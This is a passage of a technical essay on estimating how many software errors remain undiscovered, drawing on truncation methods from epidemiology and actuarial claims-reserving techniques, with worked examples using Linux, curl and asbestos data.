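The average lifetime in Qu's data is about twelve times longer for bugs introduced in 2010 than for those introduced in 2022. Most of this difference could come from the limits of the record, which runs roughly from the appearance of the "Fixes:" tag in October 2013 to 6 January 2026. The table shows which lifetimes the data could include for a bug introduced in the middle of each year.

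| Year introduced | Bugs in the data | Lifetimes that could be recorded (years) | Average lifetime (years) | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 3.3 to 15.5 | 9.9 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 0 to 11.5 | 3.9 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 0 to 7.5 | 1.7 | 54% |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 0 to 3.5 | 0.8 | 69% |

The ranges for 2010 and 2022 barely overlap, so the average for 2010 had to be higher, however fast developers were finding bugs in either period. That average, 9.9 years, is also close to the middle of its range, 9.4 years, roughly where it would be if developers had fixed and tagged bugs from 2010 at a constant rate ever since the tag appeared. It is therefore almost useless as a measure of how quickly people found bugs in 2010. The rise in the number of bugs from 1,033 to 11,334 is also more likely to come from wider use of the tag than from an elevenfold increase in errors.

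Left truncation probably makes the 31% for 2014 too low as well. Few developers used the tag at first, so many quick fixes of 2014 bugs must have gone untagged. The slower fixes came later, when more developers used the tag.

The 28% or so of fix commits that carry the tag may also be unrepresentative. If developers add the tag more often when the cause is recent and easy to trace, old bugs are under-represented in every row. If they take more care to tag fixes for serious bugs, as Qu suspects, the bias depends on whether serious bugs last longer than others.

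The comparison between 2018 and 2022 is the most reliable, since Beale found that use of the tag had levelled off by 2019. Its problem is right truncation, and Qu's counts allow a rough estimate of the effect. About 6,100 of the bugs from 2018 were found within a year and 5,200 later. For 2022, the counts are about 7,650 and, so far, only 3,440. If late finds for 2022 eventually reach just the 5,200 already recorded for 2018, the share of 2022 bugs found within a year will drop from 69% to 59%. The improvement over 2018 would then be five percentage points instead of fifteen.

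Some of that remaining gain may well be real. The number of bugs found within a year rose by a quarter between the two cohorts, and waiting longer will not reduce that number. But it could have risen because developers made more errors, found them sooner, or both.

curl's list of vulnerabilities has a similar gap at its beginning, though without a clear date. Stenberg wrote in 2017 that ten years earlier the project would often treat a crash as bad code and simply fix it, without considering whether it was a security problem. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) he adds that the first low-severity entry dates from 2006. Minor flaws that people found quickly in the early years are therefore missing from the list, while similar flaws that stayed hidden until habits changed are in it. This raises the recorded ages, and it has nothing to do with how well anyone detects errors.

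The newest work looks nearly flawless at first. The dashboard's data from January 2026 show no known vulnerabilities in curl 8.18.0, then the latest release, but that release contained the 25-year-old flaw reported in May. Stenberg expects at least the last six to ten years of his graph of known flaws per release to change as people find more.

Even that may be too short. In July 2025, the release with the most known vulnerabilities had 87 and dated from the end of 2013. By June 2026, the maximum was 101, in version 7.34.0 from December 2013, according to *A curl mountain movie* (Stenberg, 2026). At least 14 of the 39 vulnerabilities published in between had therefore been in the code for more than 11 years, and the count for 2013 was still rising twelve years later.

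## Can the true delays be recovered from found errors alone?

The true delays can be partly recovered. If a list of found errors gives the date each was made, an analyst can work out the longest each error could have taken to find and still be on the list. In the 1980s, statisticians built methods on this idea to estimate how long AIDS takes to develop after HIV infection.

The methods recover the pattern of latencies up to the longest latency the record could contain. Beyond that point, the analyst has to assume the shape of the distribution, and the estimate can depend more on that assumption than on the data.

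### Comparing each latency with the time available

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of latency *x*, as before, and let *F*(*x*) = 1 − S(*x*) be the probability that someone finds an error by age *x*. An error made *t* months before the analysis is in the list only if its latency is at most *t*, which has probability *F*(*t*). Among listed errors of that age, latency therefore has the density *f*(*x*)/*F*(*t*). Multiplying this over all the found errors gives the truncation-adjusted likelihood:

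*L* = ∏ *f*(*xᵢ*) / *F*(*tᵢ*).

The analyst picks a family of curves, such as the exponential curves that a constant hazard produces, and looks for the one that maximizes *L*. An unadjusted analysis leaves out the denominator, which amounts to assuming that every error had unlimited time to be found.

Suppose two errors each took 3 months to find, and the team made one of them 40 months ago and the other 4 months ago. If the hazard is constant, the older error's latency is 1.8 times as probable with a true mean of 3 months as with a true mean of 12. The error could have taken up to 40 months to find but took only 3, which suggests fast detection. The newer error's latency is instead 1.4 times as probable with the 12-month mean as with the 3-month mean. That error could be in the list only if it was found within 4 months, so its latency of 3 months is not evidence of fast detection.

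The calculation needs the date of the analysis as well as the two dates for each error. *Incubation Period and Serial Interval of Mpox in 2022 Global Outbreak* re-estimated the results of two earlier studies with a correction for truncation, but could not do the same for two others because they had not reported when their data ended. Charniga and colleagues advise publishing both the adjusted and the unadjusted estimate.

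The likelihood also assumes that latency has the same distribution for errors from every month. A new scanning tool that clears a backlog of old errors breaks this assumption.

### Running time backwards

The Kaplan–Meier method needs the number of errors still unfound at each age, which a list of found errors doesn't include. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) deals with the same problem in data on people who caught HIV from blood transfusions. The transfusion date gave the date of infection, but patients entered the data only when they developed AIDS, so nobody knew how many recipients carried the virus.

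Their solution was to analyze the delays in reverse time. The reverse-time hazard is the share of errors found *by* a given age that were found *at* that age. Unlike the ordinary hazard, it has only found errors in its denominator, so the analyst can count them.

The table gives an example for a team that has been working for three months.

| When the errors were made | Found in first month | Found in second month | Found in third month |
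|---|---|---|---|
| Three months ago | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Two months ago | 60 | 40 | – |
| One month ago | 120 | – | – |

The team found 210 of these 280 errors in their first month, so a simple count suggests that 75% of errors are found that quickly. The reverse-time calculation starts at the longest latency. Only the oldest group has had three months, and 50 of its 60 found errors, or 5/6, were found in the first two. The two groups that have had at least two months contain 150 errors found within two months, of which 90, or 3/5, were found in the first. Multiplying gives 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2, so half of the errors found within three months are found in the first month.

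In general, if *Dⱼ* is the number of errors found at age *j*, and *Mⱼ* is the number found by age *j* among those made at least *j* months ago, the estimate is

*F*(*t*) / *F*(*τ*) = ∏ (1 − *Dⱼ*/*Mⱼ*), taken over all ages *j* from *t* + 1 to *τ*,

where *τ* is the longest time that any error has had. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain why the left-hand side has to be a ratio. The data contain no latency longer than *τ*, so they cannot show what proportion of errors take longer than that.

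Two different teams could have produced the table above. One made 100, 200 and 400 errors in the three months and finds 60% of its errors within three months of making them. The other made 60, 120 and 240 errors and finds all of them within three months. Their lists of found errors are identical, but the first team has 420 hidden errors and the second has 140.

Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference based on retrospective ascertainment*, reached the same conclusion about the transfusion data. They could estimate some features of the incubation period, but had trouble estimating its percentiles and the total number of people infected. In the version of the data used in the *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for right-truncated data, the longest follow-up was 3.5 years. AIDS can take longer than that to develop, so the slowest cases could not appear in the data.

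According to *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression*, the AIDS data cover only diagnoses from 1982, when AIDS was discovered, to 1986, so they also miss cases that would have been diagnosed earlier. The remedy is to replace *F*(*t*) in the likelihood with *F*(*t*) − *F*(*u*), where *u* is the age an error had reached when record-keeping began. For a Linux bug from the middle of 2010, *u* would be 3.3 years and *t* would be 15.5.

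Growth makes the reverse-time estimate unreliable even below *τ*, because every figure depends on the oldest group, which is the smallest. Seaman and colleagues applied the method to 304 people in England who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. The earliest symptoms began 64 days before that date, but only 15 people had fallen ill before 2 March. They therefore stopped the estimate at 31 days, so that at least 20 people contributed to each step.

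### How much an assumed curve can add

If the analyst assumes a shape for the whole curve, the early part determines the rest, so the analyst can estimate the share of errors still hidden. But the early part may contain very little information about the rest.

Suppose every error in a list has had exactly 12 months to be found and the hazard is constant. If the true mean latency is *m* months, the found errors have a mean latency of *m* − 12/(exp(12/*m*) − 1) months.

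| True mean latency (months) | Observed mean (months) | Share found within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 98% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 86% |
| 12 | 5.0 | 63% |
| 24 | 5.5 | 39% |
| 48 | 5.8 | 22% |

The observed mean cannot exceed 6 months, however long the true mean is. When errors are very hard to find, the team finds about as many in the twelfth month as in the first, so the delays of the found errors are spread evenly over the year and average about 6 months.

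With 100 found errors, chance alone can easily move the observed mean by more than half a month, so an observed mean of 5.0 months is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with true means from about 7 to 37 months. If the observed mean is above about 5.3 months, there is no upper limit on the true means compatible with the data. A team whose true mean is 24 months would get an observed mean that high about seven times in ten.

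The range narrows with more found errors or more time in which to find them. With 1,000 found errors and the same observed mean, the range is 10 to 15 months. With only 100 found errors that each had 24 months in which to be found, the range is typically 9 to 19 months if the true mean is 12 months.

Sometimes the calculation gives no answer. If the observed mean in this example happens to exceed 6 months, the likelihood keeps rising as the assumed mean gets longer and never reaches a maximum. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues ran into this problem in simulations for *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (2014). With a constant hazard, 100 cases and a record long enough to include only a quarter of all delays, their software failed to find a maximum in 7% to 22% of runs. It almost never failed when the record was long enough to include 80% of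 delays.

The same researchers then analysed 64 French cases of lymphoma that followed treatment with anti-TNF drugs, which suppress inflammation. The longest time available for a case to appear was 529 weeks. They fitted three curves: exponential (constant hazard), Weibull (hazard that rises or falls steadily) and log-logistic (hazard that can rise and then fall).

| Assumed curve | Unadjusted mean (weeks) | Adjusted mean (weeks) | 95% interval for adjusted mean |
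|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 135 | 193 | 150 to 432 |
| Log-logistic | 171 | 567 | 207 to 1.8 trillion |
| Exponential | 135 | 581 | 264 to 7,528 |

All three adjusted means are well above the unadjusted ones, so the direction of the bias is clear. The size of the bias is uncertain because the adjusted means differ by a factor of three and one interval extends to about 35 billion years. Leroy and colleagues preferred the Weibull curve because it was closest to the reverse-time estimate, but that comparison tests a curve only within the range of the data, and two curves that agree there can differ beyond it.

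This happened with the COVID-19 deaths. The 304 people died an average of 7.1 days after their first symptoms, and only 2% survived more than 30 days. Seaman and colleagues fitted two curves in four ways each, and their estimates of the share of eventual deaths that take more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%. The two curves were much more alike over the first 31 days than in these long-run estimates.

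A similar problem arises in Qu's Linux data. The found bugs that were introduced in 2022 had an average lifetime of 0.8 years, in a record that could capture lifetimes of up to about 3.5 years. A constant hazard with a true mean of 0.86 years reproduces that average and predicts that 70% of the found bugs would be found within a year, close to the actual 69%. It also implies that developers have already found 98% of the bugs from 2022, which leaves about 190. But if finds after the first year eventually match those for 2018, about 1,760 are still to come. The good fit doesn't favor the lower figure, because the two forecasts differ only on delays longer than the 2022 record covers.

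### Using growth once, not twice

The likelihood above ignores how many errors the list contains from each month, which can waste information. Seaman and colleagues give an example, adapted here to errors. A list contains 20 errors from last month, half found at once and half a month later, and none from this month. The truncation-adjusted likelihood implies that people find half of all errors at once. But if the team made as many errors this month as last, the absence of any from this month suggests that people find fewer than half at once.

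An analyst can use such information by modelling the number of errors made and their latency together. Nobody knows the number of errors, but a team knows how much work it finished each month and may be willing to assume that the number of errors was proportional to it. In the cases Seaman and colleagues calculated, ignoring growth was at worst equivalent to discarding a third of the sample if the growth rate had to be estimated, and 42% if it was known.

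Correcting for growth makes the estimated delay sensitive to the growth rate used. For the COVID-19 deaths, the estimated mean delay was 19 days with a growth rate of 0.11 per day, taken from the data, and 36 days with an earlier estimate of 0.14. The growth formula for a constant hazard is just as sensitive. Solving it for the true mean gives *m* = 1/(1/observed mean − *r*), where *r* is the growth rate. An observed mean of 5.03 months implies a true mean of 12 months if work doubles every 6 months, 17 if it doubles every 5, and 39 if it doubles every 4.

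Applying this formula to an estimate that already allows for truncation is a mistake. The truncation-adjusted likelihood compares each error only with others made on the same date, so the number made on that date cancels out and growth cannot bias the result. Suppose the true mean is 6 months and work doubles every 6 months. The likelihood gives about 6 months, which the formula would raise to nearly 20. With a true mean of 12 months, the formula would give a negative number.

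Park and colleagues warn that early estimates containing this mistake may remain in use, because researchers rarely have the resources to redo them. Modelling growth and latency in a single likelihood is not double correction, because the model uses growth to help predict how many errors are missing and allows for them only once.

### How well the methods perform

Park and colleagues tested ten methods on simulated epidemics that grew or shrank at steady rates of up to 0.2 per day. The delays averaged 3.6, 5.9 or 8.3 days, and they ran each method on 200 cases observed by day 30. Some methods adjusted for truncation, some for the rounding of dates to whole days, some for both and one for neither.

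The methods that handled both problems did best. Under steady growth, the best was a joint model of case numbers and delays. In simulated epidemics that rose and fell, the truncation-adjusted likelihood with the exact times treated as unknown did best, and Park and colleagues generally recommend this method. A simpler version, which allows each delay to be off by up to a day in either direction, was only slightly more biased and needed about a tenth of the computing time.

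Methods that corrected for one problem or none missed the true mean by up to 50%. The best of them dropped the last ten days of data, much as Shape of Code dropped the last ten kernel releases. This method requires a good guess about how much to drop, and the right amount depends on the delay the analyst is trying to estimate.

Even the recommended method could not estimate the mean with any precision when growth was very fast and delays were long. At the fastest growth rate, cases doubled every 3.5 days, so the longest average delay, 8.3 days, was about 2.4 doubling times. That ratio corresponds to a mean latency of about 14 months for work that doubles every 6 months, and between 5 and 6 months for work growing as fast as agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub. If errors in such work last anywhere near as long as the 2.1 years that Qu reports for Linux, found errors alone will not give a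 usable estimate while the growth continues.

The methods do work when delays are short compared with the record. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020) estimated a corrected mean incubation period for COVID-19 from 65 cases known by 20 January 2020. The estimate rose by only 0.15 days when they used 162 cases known by 9 February.

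Park and colleagues also used records of the time from first symptoms to a test in the 2014 to 2015 Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone. They estimated the delay from the cases known at the end of each of four 60-day periods, then compared the result with an estimate that included later tests. When cases were growing fastest, truncation shortened the observed mean by about half a day, and the better methods came close to correcting this. But the true mean delay had risen from about 5 days to about 7 as cases increased, possibly because laboratories were overloaded. This change was larger than the bias from truncation, and none of the methods fully accounted for it.

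### When the date of origin is uncertain

The likelihood uses the date when an error was made to calculate both the latency and the time available to find the error. If the tracing algorithm SZZ dates an error a year too early, both are a year too long.

The method that Park and colleagues recommend can allow for this. The analyst gives the earliest and latest possible dates, and the calculation averages over the dates in between. It usually treats those dates as equally likely, but when work is growing, later dates are more likely. If work doubles every 6 months, errors made during a 12-month window are made on average 7.3 months into it, not 6, so treating all dates as equally likely makes latencies look too long. *Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure* (Arntzen, Fiocco and Geskus, 2024) reports this effect from earlier simulations of a growing epidemic. The effect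 hardly matters when dates are uncertain by a day, as in most of Park and colleagues' work, but it could matter when they are uncertain by months.

Keeping only the errors with reliable dates can make the estimated delays too short. Researchers in Italy used only well-dated cases when they estimated the incubation period of mpox from 30 of the first 255 confirmed cases. Arntzen and colleagues simulated what happens if people remember recent exposures more precisely than distant ones. Short incubation periods then have better dates, so keeping only the well-dated cases underestimates the median, and underestimates the 95th percentile by more. A list of bugs would have the same bias if later rewriting of the code had made the origins of old bugs harder to trace.

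A better approach is to keep the poorly dated errors and look for other evidence of their age. *Estimation of delay to diagnosis and incidence in HIV using indirect evidence* does this for patients whose date of infection is unknown. The possible dates run from a patient's sixteenth birthday or the start of 1980 to the date of diagnosis, but biological markers that change after infection help narrow the range. For software, an analyst can test old releases for the bug. It originated between the earliest release that has it and the last release before that without it.

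## How do insurers count claims that have happened but not been reported?

Insurers have to estimate unreported claims even when the data are poor. They collect premiums before they know what the policies will cost, and at any date they have not yet heard about some of the accidents they must pay for. Bornhuetter and Ferguson noted in *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972) that New York law requires every insurer to hold reserves for all its losses to date, "whether reported or unreported".

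Insurers call unreported claims "incurred but not reported", or IBNR. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Loss Reserving* separates these claims from those an insurer knows about but has not finished paying. In practice, "reported" means recorded in the insurer's books, as *Loss Reserving Methods* points out, so a claim can count as unreported for a while after someone has made it. Bornhuetter and Ferguson also include in IBNR later increases in the cost of known claims, but the narrower meaning is enough for counting errors.

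Reporting delays vary widely between types of insurance. *Outstanding Claims Reserves* (Hardy, 2022), a study note for trainee actuaries, explains that people report car accidents fairly quickly, while an injury from medical malpractice may not be apparent for some time. Insurers settle about 40% of car insurance claims in the calendar year of the accident, but only about 1% of malpractice losses. A bug that produces wrong results without crashing the program is more like a malpractice injury than a car accident.

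### The chain-ladder method

The chain-ladder method is the most widely used way to estimate outstanding claims. Its origins are obscure, according to Open Actuarial Textbooks, but it was well established by the early 1970s. It starts from a delay triangle, a table with a row for each period of origin and a column for each age, in which the cells for future dates are empty. Insurers usually enter amounts of money in the triangle, but the method also works with claim counts.

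The triangle below shows errors for a team that has worked for four quarters. Each entry is the total number of errors found in one quarter's work by a given age. Age is measured in quarters, and the quarter in which the team made the errors is the first.

| Quarter of origin | Found by 1st quarter of age | By 2nd | By 3rd | By 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 60 | 75 | 84 |
| Second | 80 | 120 | 150 | – |
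| Third | 160 | 240 | – | – |
| Fourth | 320 | – | – | – |

The analyst first works out how much the totals grow from one age to the next. Three quarters of origin have reached their second quarter of age. Their finds grew from 40 + 80 + 160 = 280 to 60 + 120 + 240 = 420, a growth factor of 1.5. The next factor is (75 + 150) / (60 + 120) = 1.25, and the last is 84/75 = 1.12. If *Cᵢₖ* is the number of errors from quarter *i* found by age *k*, the factor is

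*fₖ* = ∑ *Cᵢ,ₖ₊₁* / ∑ *Cᵢₖ*,

summed over the quarters that have reached age *k* + 1.

The analyst then multiplies each quarter's latest total by the factors for the ages it has not yet reached. All three factors apply to the newest quarter, so its 320 finds give an estimated total of 320 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.12 = 672.

| Quarter of origin | Found so far | Remaining growth | Projected finds by 4th quarter of age | Still to be found by then |
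|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 | 1.00 | 84 | 0 |
| Second | 150 | 1.12 | 168 | 18 |
| Third | 240 | 1.40 | 336 | 96 |
| Fourth | 320 | 2.10 | 672 | 352 |
| Total | 794 | | 1,260 | 466 |

This is equivalent to the reverse-time calculation of Lagakos and colleagues, who multiplied the reciprocals of these growth factors. Here 1/2.1, or 48%, of the errors found within four quarters are found in the first quarter. The chain ladder also uses the delays to estimate how many errors are still to be found.

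As with the truncation-adjusted likelihood, steady growth does not bias the result, but a sudden change in the growth rate can. If volume is constant, the work finished in a quarter has had an average of 1.5 months of follow-up when the quarter ends. If volume doubles over the quarter, the average is 1.3 months. So when growth has just begun, the newest work has had less follow-up than older work had at the same stage, and the projection is slightly too low.

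Most of the estimate depends on very little data. The newest quarter accounts for 352 of the 466 errors still to be found, and the only evidence about it is its count of 320. The problem is worse when delays are long. In Hardy's example of long-tailed insurance, the method multiplies the newest year's payments of 109 by almost 100.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommend checking the projection by predicting how many claims will arrive in the next period and comparing this with the number that do. The team above would expect to find 18 + 60 + 160 = 238 more errors in its existing work next quarter. A large difference would show that something had changed, but would not identify the cause.

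#### Mixing two kinds of work

Bornhuetter and Ferguson also warn against combining kinds of business that have different delays and grow at different rates. The same warning applies to a triangle that mixes human-written and AI-written work. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers find 80% of the errors in human-written work and 40% of those in AI-written work in the first quarter, and the rest in the second. Human-written work has 100 errors every quarter, while the errors in AI-written work double each quarter, from 100 to 200 to 400.

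The combined finds grow from 120 to 200 for the first quarter's work and from 160 to 300 for the second's, which gives a growth factor of 1.79. The newest quarter has 240 finds, so the projection is 429. This is below the true number, 500, because the factor comes from quarters with a smaller share of slow errors than the newest one. Separate triangles would give the right answer, as long as each holds enough errors for its factors to be reliable.

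### Errors found after the triangle ends

The total of 1,260 covers only errors found by the fourth quarter of age. To estimate the ultimate count, which also includes errors found later, the analyst multiplies this total by a tail factor. *The Estimation of Loss Development Tail Factors*, a report by a working party of the Casualty Actuarial Society, defines the tail factor as the additional development after the oldest age in the triangle. If people find only 84% of errors by the fourth quarter of age, the tail factor is 1/0.84, or 1.19, and the total rises to 1,500.

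The analyst cannot calculate the 84% from the triangle. In the oldest quarter's work, the team found 40, 20, 15 and 9 errors in successive quarters. Each number is between 50% and 75% of the one before, but the analyst has to guess how the series continues.

| Assumed finds in each later quarter, as a share of the quarter before | Tail factor | Ultimate count for all four quarters |
|---|---|---|
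| 50% | 1.11 | 1,395 |
| 64% | 1.19 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 1.43 | 1,800 |
| 90% | 1.96 | 2,475 |

A simple rule of thumb is to reuse the last growth factor as the tail factor, which gives 1.12 × 1,260 = 1,411. *Estimating Tail Development Factors* (2006) warns that such simple methods tend to greatly underestimate the tail when late claims taper off slowly. More elaborate methods fit a curve to the growth factors, but Shoun (2025), in *Improved Estimation of Parametric Tail Factor Models*, notes that the data for this are usually sparse and volatile. A team that has delegated work to AI systems for only a year or two has no old AI-written work to estimate a tail from.

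### What happens when detection slows

The chain-ladder method assumes that errors in new work will be discovered in the same pattern as errors in old work. Suppose the team's output and its errors keep doubling, but reviewers cannot keep up, and they find 160 errors in the newest quarter's work instead of 320. The growth factors come from older work and do not change, so the projection for the newest quarter is 160 × 2.1 = 336, half of the previous 672.

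The team has made as many errors as before and found fewer of them, yet the estimate of errors still to be found in that quarter's work drops from 352 to 176. The triangle would be the same if the team had made half as many errors and found them at the old speed.

The estimate is worse if the slowdown affects older work too. Suppose that during the latest quarter, reviewers find half the usual number of errors in the work from every quarter. The growth factors then fall to 1.36, 1.17 and 1.06. With the same tail factor, the estimated ultimate count falls from 1,500 to about 880, and the estimated number of errors still hidden falls from 706 to about 305. The real number still hidden rises to about 925.

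Faster detection makes the projection too high. If a new scanning tool finds 480 of the newest quarter's 800 errors in the first quarter, the projection rises to 1,008.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson describe how growth magnifies this kind of mistake. In their example, an insurer's business grows by 30% a year, and it sets its reserve using the previous year's late claims as a percentage of premiums. Late claims came to 10% of premiums in 1969 and 11.5% in 1970, so the insurer reserves 11.5% of premiums for 1971, or $1.95 million. The increase in 1970 came from an extra $200,000 in claims from one old accident year. If this happened because claims now take longer to develop, the same thing will happen to every later accident year, and each of those is larger, so the correct reserve is $3.04 million. Bornhuetter and Ferguson call the method's result "woefully inadequate" in such conditions.

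### Using the volume of work

Bornhuetter and Ferguson combine the estimate with a prior expectation to make it less dependent on the newest count. Insurers usually base this expectation on premiums. A team could base it on the number of work items it has finished.

Suppose the team finished 1,000 work items in its first quarter, 2,000 in the second, 4,000 in the third and 8,000 in the fourth. The chain-ladder projections for the first three quarters are 84, 168 and 336 errors, or 84 per thousand items. At the same rate, the newest quarter's 8,000 items should yield 672 errors by their fourth quarter of age.

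The growth factors imply that 1/2.1 of these should be found in the first quarter and the other 52.4% later. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate adds the expected later finds to the actual finds so far:

160 + 672 × (1 − 1/2.1) = 160 + 352 = 512.

Hardy shows that the result is also a weighted average of the chain-ladder projection and the prior expectation. The weight on the chain-ladder projection is the share of all finds expected by now, which is 48% here. This weight rises to 89% by the third quarter of age, so the prior matters most when there is the least data.

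If detection has slowed, the result of 512 is much closer than 336, but it is still 160 too low because the method leaves the forecast of later finds unchanged and never makes up the shortfall from the first quarter. If the team really made half as many errors, 512 is 176 too high.

In *A Bayesian Credibility Formula for IBNR Counts*, Robbin compares this method with the chain ladder and with a simpler method that subtracts the number found so far from the number originally expected. The table shows all three applied to the newest quarter.

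| Method | Still to be found by 4th quarter of age | Total | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder | 176 | 336 | the team made half as many errors as expected |
| Bornhuetter–Ferguson | 352 | 512 | the low count was chance and later finds are normal |
| Prior expectation minus finds so far | 512 | 672 | detection is late but catches up by the fourth quarter |

Robbin's formula takes a weighted average of the three, with weights that depend on how confident the analyst is in the expected total and in the pattern of delays. This makes the choice explicit, but the analyst has to base that confidence on something other than the newest count.

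*Discussion by Hugh G. White*, a reply to Bornhuetter and Ferguson's paper, considers the opposite case, in which reported claims are 8% higher than expected. The actuary could assume that claims are arriving faster and lower the reserve, assume that the excess is chance and leave the reserve alone, or assume that the expectation was too low and raise the reserve. White calls all three reasonable but none satisfactory "without further extensive investigation". White would use expected losses to check a reserve but avoid setting it from them where possible, because that ignores most of the available information. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advise using expected losses when in doubt.

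According to the *Bornhuetter-Ferguson Initial Expected Loss Ratio Working Party Paper*, actuaries now use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method almost universally, but the choice of prior varies greatly and leaves wide room for judgment. This choice is especially hard for AI-written work. An error rate from last year's tools may be too high for this year's, and the past rate is itself an estimate based on found errors. If that estimate assumed too short a tail for earlier quarters, the prior is too low.

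### Mack's standard error

The methods so far give a single number with no indication of its uncertainty. *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) derives a standard error for the chain ladder without assuming a particular probability distribution. In terms of errors, its assumptions are as follows.

- However many errors from a quarter's work have been found by age *k*, the expected number by age *k* + 1 is *fₖ* times as many.
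- The variance of the number found by age *k* + 1 is proportional to the number found by age *k*. The constant of proportionality is *σₖ²*.
- Different quarters of origin are independent of each other.

If *U* is the projected total for one quarter's work, the squared standard error is

*U*² × ∑ (*σₖ²* / *fₖ²*) × (1/*Cₖ* + 1/*Sₖ*),

summed over the growth factors still to be applied. *Cₖ* is the number of errors from that quarter's work found, or projected to be found, by age *k*. *Sₖ* is the number found by age *k* in the older work from which the analyst estimated *fₖ*. The term with *Cₖ* allows for chance in future discoveries, and the term with *Sₖ* allows for error in the growth factor.

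The analyst estimates *σₖ²* from how much the growth ratios differ between quarters. In the triangle above they do not differ at all, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. This is too small, because even if the remaining 352 finds varied only as much as independent random events do, their standard deviation would be about 19.

To make the example more realistic, suppose the team had found 64 and 116 errors from its first two quarters' work by their second quarter of age, instead of 60 and 120. The growth factors stay the same because the sums do, but the individual ratios now vary. The estimates of *σₖ²* are 0.30 for the first factor and 0.61 for the second. The last factor is based on only one ratio, and Mack's rule for this case gives an estimate of 0.30. The newest quarter's projection is 672 with a standard error of 58, which is 16% of the 352 errors still to be found.

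If detection slows and the newest quarter has only 160 finds, the same formula gives 336 with a standard error of 32. The standard error shrinks with the estimate, and the original projection of 672 is more than ten standard errors away. Mack warns that the formula leaves out "specification error", the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future will differ from the past.

One of Mack's examples, from mortgage guarantee insurance, has the same ambiguity. Claims from the newest year stood at 13,121, about a seventh of the figure for the year three years earlier at the same age. The standard error for the newest year was 133% of its estimated reserve, compared with 26% for all years together. The uncertainty is much larger than in the team's example because past growth ratios varied widely, but an insurer still could not tell from the triangle whether the newest year had few claims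 or slow ones.

#### Can the triangle reveal a slowdown?

A major change in claims handling affects many periods of origin at once, as a new scanning tool does, and Mack notes that this can break the assumption that those periods are independent.

Hardy describes Mack's test for such changes. The analyst marks each growth ratio as above or below the median for its age, then counts the marks of each kind along each diagonal of the triangle. Each diagonal covers one calendar period. If nearly all the ratios from one period are low, detection or reporting probably slowed then.

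The test needs a larger triangle than the team has. If detection slowed for work of every age, only two ratios on the latest diagonal could be compared with others, and both could easily be low by chance. If detection slowed only for the newest work, the test would miss it, because that work does not yet have a growth ratio. Even Hardy's ten-year triangle passes the test (p = 0.49), although a graph of its data suggests that claims from later years are developing less.

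Mack's *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) rejects the impression that the chain ladder needs few assumptions. More than one set of assumptions can lead to the same projection. Hardy explains that fitting independent Poisson counts to the triangle by maximum likelihood gives exactly the chain-ladder result, but *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound Poisson setting* points out that the Poisson model is inconsistent with Mack's. The two models can therefore give the same estimate with different margins of error. The Poisson margin is often too narrow because real claims usually vary more than the model allows. Counts of discovered errors probably do too, since one audit can uncover many at once.

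### The asbestos claims

Asbestos is the best-known case in which estimates of late claims failed. Asbestos-related diseases appear 10 to 45 years after first exposure, so insurers and manufacturers had to predict claims decades ahead.

The Manville Trust pays people harmed by the products of Johns Manville, once the largest American producer of asbestos. During the company's bankruptcy, experts told the court to expect between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over the trust's life, up to 2049. According to *Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern* (2002), the trust began processing claims in November 1988 and had received 132,670 by the end of 1989 and 538,699 by the end of 2001.

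Later forecasts were little better. Austern, the trust's general counsel, gave the US Senate these successive estimates of how many claims would arrive from 2002 to 2049.

| Year of forecast | Claims expected from 2002 to 2049 |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 48,600 |
| 1995 | 266,000 |
| 1997 | 333,500 |
| 2000 | 441,000 |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 |

The forecast for the same 48 years rose 29-fold in eight years. The 2001 figure is an average of forecasts that ranged from 750,000 to 2.7 million, depending on which past years were used to calibrate them.

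These forecasts used medical projections instead of a chain ladder, but they failed because of a similar assumption. They tied the number of claims to the number of people expected to fall ill from asbestos, and assumed that those people would fall ill, see a doctor and then find a lawyer. Austern cites evidence that claimants were no longer following this sequence. The number of claims also depended on what led people to file them.

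The asbestos claims also came from early exposures, just as the errors found so far tend to be early ones when delays are long. People who filed in 2000 had typically first been exposed between 1952 and 1961, but American asbestos use peaked in 1972 and 1973. Most of the exposure from the peak years had not yet led to any claims.

The cost estimates rose too. AM Best, which rates insurers, raised its estimate of what American property and casualty insurers would eventually pay for asbestos from $40 billion in 1997 to $65 billion in May 2001, according to Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses* (2001). While AM Best still held that estimate, World Insurance Report's *US asbestos losses almost "fully funded"* put the amount insurers had not yet provided for at just $3 billion.

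AM Best then raised the estimate to $75 billion in December 2009. Altonji (2010), presenting the agency's view, attributed the rise partly to "stubbornly high annual losses" and a growing share of claims for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The estimate reached $85 billion in 2012 (Claims Journal, *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*, 2012) and later $100 billion (Out-Law News, *US insurers' expected asbestos liability to increase, says agency*). By 2016, when insurers had provided nearly $85 billion, AM Best wrote that there was "no way of knowing where the end is" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2016).

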